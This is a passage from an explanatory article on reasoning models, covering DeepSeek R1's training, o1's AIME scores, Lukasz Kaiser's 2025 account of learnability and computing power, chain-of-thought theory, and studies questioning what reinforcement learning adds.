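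R1-Zero's text was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so Guo and colleagues started training the finished model, R1, on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. At that stage the model scored 59% on the AIME, and a round of reinforcement learning raised this to 74%. They added a reward for staying in one language, which slightly lowered performance. After another round of fine-tuning and one more of reinforcement learning, R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME. It also solved 97.3% of a sample of 500 problems from MATH, a much harder test than GSM8K. R1 has about 15,000 times fewer weights than a model would need, on the 2021 trend, to score 80% on GSM8K.

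### Why it had not worked in 2015

Kaiser and Sutskever had decided against reinforcement learning for the Neural GPU because "such non-differentiable models do not learn well at present". Non-differentiable models make discrete choices, such as picking a word. Nine years later, both worked on o1, which learned through reinforcement learning.

The basic formula was not new. Lambert, a researcher who has built openly documented reasoning models, gives three reasons why it works now in his lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models*: training has become more stable, math and code provide clear rewards, and, since around 2024, the starting models have been good enough.

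The starting model matters so much because it must sometimes solve a problem to earn a reward. A network that guesses the 21 bits of a 20-bit sum at random gets them all right about once in two million attempts, so it would almost never earn one. A model that solves a problem 15.6% of the time, which was R1-Zero's average on the AIME before training, has a 93% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. Developers still choose problems carefully. Many keep only those that the model solves roughly 20% to 80% of the time, according to Lambert, and some also discard any group of attempts that are all right or all wrong.

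### The AIME scores

Kaiser illustrates the effect of this training with AIME scores of about 13% for GPT-4-class models, 56% for o1-preview and 83% for o1. These match figures in OpenAI's announcement, but they are majority-vote scores, meaning that the model answered each problem 64 times and only its most common answer counted. The announcement's appendix also gives the accuracy of single answers.

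| Model | Single answer | Majority vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

The main text of the announcement gives 12% for GPT-4o, which matches neither column. The improvement is about as large either way, at 65 points for single answers and 70 for majority votes. But a user who asks o1 once should expect the single-answer score, which is lower, and that is also the score to compare with R1-Zero's 77.9%. With a majority vote, R1-Zero reached 86.7%. DeepSeek's published method produced results at least as good as o1's on this test. It is therefore a reasonable guide to what this kind of training can do, though this doesn't prove that OpenAI used the same algorithm.

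OpenAI also combined o1 with the approach from 2021. It sampled 1,000 answers from o1 for each problem and ranked them with a learned scoring function. With this method, o1 got 93% of the problems right.

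## 2025 and 2026: Kaiser's account of reasoning models and the evidence for it

In an OpenAI Forum talk in October 2025, a year after o1 came out, Kaiser fit recurrent networks, Transformers and reasoning models into one argument. He said that machines must learn from less data, that they need to be computationally powerful to do so, and that progress in AI consists largely of finding ways to train ever more powerful models. He called this a very simple picture and said it can't be fully true for that reason.

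### Why less data matters

Kaiser cares about data mainly because of science. Someone preparing for a programming contest might have 100,000 examples to learn from, but a mathematician studying an unusual object may have only three or four papers about it. Larger models alone don't solve this. According to Kaiser, the researchers who first measured how performance improves with model size hoped that bigger models would need less training data. Later corrections showed that the data must grow roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

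He supported the link between computing power and data mostly with examples, such as parsing, which means working out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Little training data exists for parsing, and Transformers beat recurrent networks at it by a wide margin. He didn't explain in general why more memory and more steps should reduce the number of examples a model needs, but binary addition suggests a reason. A model that can take one step per digit only has to learn a table with eight rows, while a model with a fixed number of steps has to learn some rule that covers every possible run of carries at once.

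Kaiser admitted that "learnable" is the weaker half of his account. Computing power has a precise mathematical meaning, but researchers made these models trainable by trying many tricks. He compared this to building planes by flapping things, without a theory of aerodynamics.

### Memory and computation

Kaiser compared the three kinds of model by the resources they can use. In the table, n is the number of tokens in the input and m is the number in the chain of thought.

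| | Recurrent network | Transformer | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | constant | grows with n | grows with n + m |
| Computation | grows with n | grows with n² | grows with (n + m)² |
| Parallel work | little | whole text at once in training | little, because the chain grows one token at a time |
| Training data | any text | any text | problems with checkable answers |
| Starting point | random weights | random weights | a pre-trained model |

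The squares come from attention, which makes about n²/2 comparisons per layer for n tokens. A 100-token question takes about 5,000 comparisons per layer, but if the model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before answering, the total rises to about 51 million. The model's output also determines when it stops, so a hard problem can get more memory and computation than an easy one of the same length. Kaiser showed a reasoning model that spent 23 minutes on an International Mathematical Olympiad problem before giving the correct answer.

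These figures count the work that the hardware does. They don't say how long a procedure the model can carry out.

### What written steps add in theory

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, had answered that question two years before the talk. They asked which yes-or-no problems a Transformer can solve if it may write t tokens before its answer, and compared it with a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape one step at a time. Leaving aside some logarithmic factors, they proved that

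TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n) and CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²).

CoT(t) is the set of problems that a Transformer can solve with t written tokens. TIME and SPACE are the sets that a Turing machine can solve within a given number of steps or a given amount of tape, and ⊆ means that the second set contains the first. The memory and time Kaiser describes therefore closely match the upper limits. However, the theorem guarantees only that a Transformer with t tokens can carry out any procedure that takes a Turing machine t steps.

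In the proof, the Transformer writes one token for each step of the Turing machine. To find the current symbol on a tape cell, it attends to the last step that wrote there. This requires an exact match between two numbers, which is awkward because attention produces averages, and the same count gives different values when divided by 50 and by 60. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by turning each number x into a vector φ(x), which is (x, 1, −x, −1) rescaled to length 1. Dividing all four entries by 50 or 60 before rescaling does not change φ(x). Since φ(q) · φ(k) equals 1 only when q = k, attention can pick out the right step.

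The power a chain adds depends on its length. Assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, a Transformer without written steps can't simulate every finite automaton, a simple machine from Kaiser's old field. Addition needs only a two-state automaton, but it has a shortcut that some other automata seem to lack. A chain that grows with the logarithm of the input length adds little. One that grows in proportion to the input is enough to simulate every finite automaton, and chains of polynomial length let a Transformer solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a related result that, for models that store numbers with finite precision, written steps let a Transformer with a fixed number of layers solve serial problems that would otherwise need more and more layers.

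So there is good theoretical support for Kaiser's claim about computing power. But Merrill and Sabharwal assume an idealized form of attention and numbers whose precision grows slowly with the length of the text, and they prove only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) also addresses learning, though such a theorem holds only for the tasks and training procedure it assumes.

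### Looking up the zoo's opening hours

Kaiser's own example of a learned procedure is finding out when the San Francisco Zoo opens today. An ordinary language model would need to have memorized the opening times of every zoo in the world, and these may have changed since its training. A reasoning model can search the web, read the zoo's page and copy out the time. It can do this for any zoo after practicing on only a few examples, including some awkward ones, such as a page in another language or a first search that finds nothing.

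Reinforcement learning makes this possible, because the search engine doesn't have to be something that calculus can handle.

As with addition, a short procedure replaces a very long list. This leaves the model with less to learn, but it relies on a great deal of earlier learning, since the model must already know how to read web pages in many languages. The method also requires that someone has published the opening hours, so it helps less with the scientific questions Kaiser started from, where the answer isn't on any page.

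### Do the AIME scores show learning from less data?

Kaiser's main evidence for the data claim is the jump in AIME scores from GPT-4-class models to o1. He said the earlier models had trained on almost the whole internet, while the improvement came from reinforcement learning on math and coding problems. He added that this set of problems was far smaller than the internet, though not tiny.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data. A reasoning model starts from a network already trained on a vast amount of text, including mathematics. It also writes much longer answers than GPT-4o, so part of the gain comes from computation at test time. OpenAI has not published how many problems or how much computing power it used to train o1. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for which such figures exist, made about 5.3 million attempts during training. Even at 1,000 tokens per attempt, the model would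 have generated more than five billion tokens of text.

A fairer test would train two copies of the same pre-trained model on the same problems with equal computation. One copy would imitate written solutions, the other would learn by reinforcement, and the researchers would compare their accuracy as they increased the number of problems. The existing scores do support the claim that a model can improve a lot without more solutions written by people. In effect, developers replaced human-written data with computation. That is close to what Kaiser's argument predicts, but it is a weaker claim than saying the model learned mathematics from little data.

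*The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026) disputes the claim more directly. It argues that recent progress comes mainly from huge amounts of high-quality data made for specific tasks, not from models that learn more from each example. If so, reasoning models may have changed the kind of data developers need more than the amount. Kaiser's argument could still hold for future models, but the AIME scores would be poor evidence for it.

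### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The small number of practice problems would be much less surprising if pre-training had already given the model most of its mathematical ability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

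Whether reinforcement learning improves a model's score can depend on how many attempts the model gets at each problem. In a hypothetical example, a pre-trained model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. It scores 5% on average with one attempt per problem, but with 128 it will almost certainly solve all ten. After reinforcement learning, it solves eight of the problems 60% of the time and never solves the other two. Its average score with one attempt rises to 48%, but its score with 128 falls to 80%.

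Yue and colleagues found this pattern in open models with up to 32 billion weights. The trained versions solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both were allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the largest original model's success rate with 128 attempts was about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version's. In one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with a single attempt, while the share solved in 256 attempts fell.

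With so many attempts, a model might reach some right answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought for the hardest GSM8K problems the models had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. The original model had solved 25 of these and had written at least one sound chain for 24 of them. They saw the same pattern in code, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible.

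Distillation, a different kind of training in which a model imitates the output of a stronger one, did extend what a model could solve. After a small model learned from chains of thought written by DeepSeek-R1, it outperformed its original version, however many attempts both were given.

These results weaken the data claim more than the case for reinforcement learning. They suggest that the practice problems mostly taught the models to use methods they already had. Kaiser said something similar when he answered a question after his talk. He said that pre-training builds a kind of map of concepts, and reinforcement learning teaches the model to use it better. But using a method reliably is a large part of having learned it, so a network that gets a sum right only once in 128 tries hasn't learned to add.

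It is also unclear how far the findings extend beyond these models and training runs. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning would take a model beyond the original's abilities. It plausibly could, because although a model learns nothing from problems it never solves, practice on easier ones may enable it to solve the harder ones. Kaiser and Sutskever used a curriculum based on this idea for the Neural GPU. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum can add reasoning ability that the original model lacked.

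In his talk, Kaiser described a colleague who gave a reasoning model a mathematics paper and asked it to improve on one of the theorems. After 17 minutes, the model found a better bound than the researchers had. Reasoning models can therefore do more than repeat published solutions, but this example doesn't show how much of the ability came from reinforcement learning and how much from pre-training.

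### Long chains of steps

For a procedure such as addition, a model also has to carry out many steps in a row without a mistake. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks, so ten disks take 1,023. Shojaee and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested the reasoning models of the time on puzzles of this kind. The models solved small versions, but above a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Even putting the Tower of Hanoi algorithm in the prompt didn't help much.

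Alex Lawsen replied that the largest versions needed more text than the models could write, and that some of the river-crossing puzzles in the test had no solution. Lawsen also found that models could write a short program to print the moves. The failures therefore don't show that the models lacked the procedure. Carrying it out is still hard, because a model that gets 99.9% of its moves right would make all 1,023 moves without an error only 36% of the time.

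In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) ran a more controlled test of length generalization. They generated more than 23 million statements in propositional logic, each with a proof, and trained open language models to decide whether a statement was true or false. One version of each model wrote a proof before answering, and the other answered immediately. They trained both versions on statements whose proofs were no longer than the median, then tested them on statements with longer proofs.

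Writing proofs usually helped when the statements were varied and the proofs fairly short. It hurt on narrower families of statements, most of all on variations of the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole holds at least two). Proofs of these variations can grow exponentially with the number of pigeons, and a model with 7 billion weights did up to 50 percentage points better on them when it answered without writing a proof.

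This is surprising, since written steps ought to help most on long problems. The models that wrote proofs tended to make fewer wrong judgments, but on long problems they often failed to finish. The Kempner Institute's summary of the work, *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), suggests that long chains dilute the information the model needs for its answer. Some of the narrow tasks may also have a shortcut. In one family, a model can decide whether a statement is true just by checking whether one proposition appears in a list. Attention can do this in a single step, so writing a proof only adds chances for error.

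These models learned by imitating proofs from a fixed search program. Reinforcement learning might have taught them to write shorter proofs or to stop in time, so the experiment does not directly test models like o1. It does show that a chain of thought does not guarantee length generalization, even though in theory it gives the model the steps it needs. Tong and colleagues also found that the models sometimes reached a correct verdict without a valid proof.

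### What Kaiser thinks is missing

By 2025 Kaiser was looking for improvement in a different place than he had ten years earlier. Asked about the main obstacles, he said he wasn't sure the solution lay in the network's architecture. He thought the way a model learns its chains of thought mattered more, including what it gets rewarded for and how training divides the credit among the steps. He also judged success differently. He and Sutskever had tested whether the Neural GPU gave exact answers on inputs 100 times as long as those it was trained on, while the talk was about how much data a model needs and gave no results for length generalization. He still wanted a model that was powerful, trainable and able to work in parallel.

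The limit that concerns Kaiser most is the need for verifiable data. A program can check a number or a piece of code, but it can't check whether a joke suits a particular group of people in a bar. He thinks science also needs the kind of intuition and metaphor that no program can check. Researchers could train a model to judge such answers, but they would face the problem that DeepSeek had with trained verifiers.

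He would also like models to reason in parallel, and expects that they would have to learn this during training. The length of the chain is a separate problem, because everything the model writes has to stay in its context, and long contexts use a lot of memory and computation.

Reasoning models depend on pre-training, and Kaiser hopes that reinforcement learning can one day start from weaker models. Noam Brown, another OpenAI researcher, also said in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* that a pre-trained model needs a certain level of ability before extra thinking helps it much. Kaiser sees one advantage in the present arrangement for university researchers, who can't afford large-scale pre-training but can take an open model and experiment with how it learns to reason.

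### The interviews since the talk

Kaiser returned to these questions in an interview with Jon Hernandez, which TeamDay's *Lukasz Kaiser* (2025) dates to 19 December 2025. The show's description, *The Brain Behind OpenAI & Google* (2025), lists a chapter on whether the objections to language models raised by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, also apply to reasoning models. Sutton had argued that language models learn to imitate what people write instead of learning from their own experience.

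By June 2026, according to the notes for his Unsupervised Learning interview, Kaiser was using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, every day and had become ten times as productive in his research. He was also unsure, according to the notes, whether Transformers can generalize the way people do. The interview also covered reinforcement learning beyond verifiable tasks, generalization to the physical world, and what might replace the Transformer.
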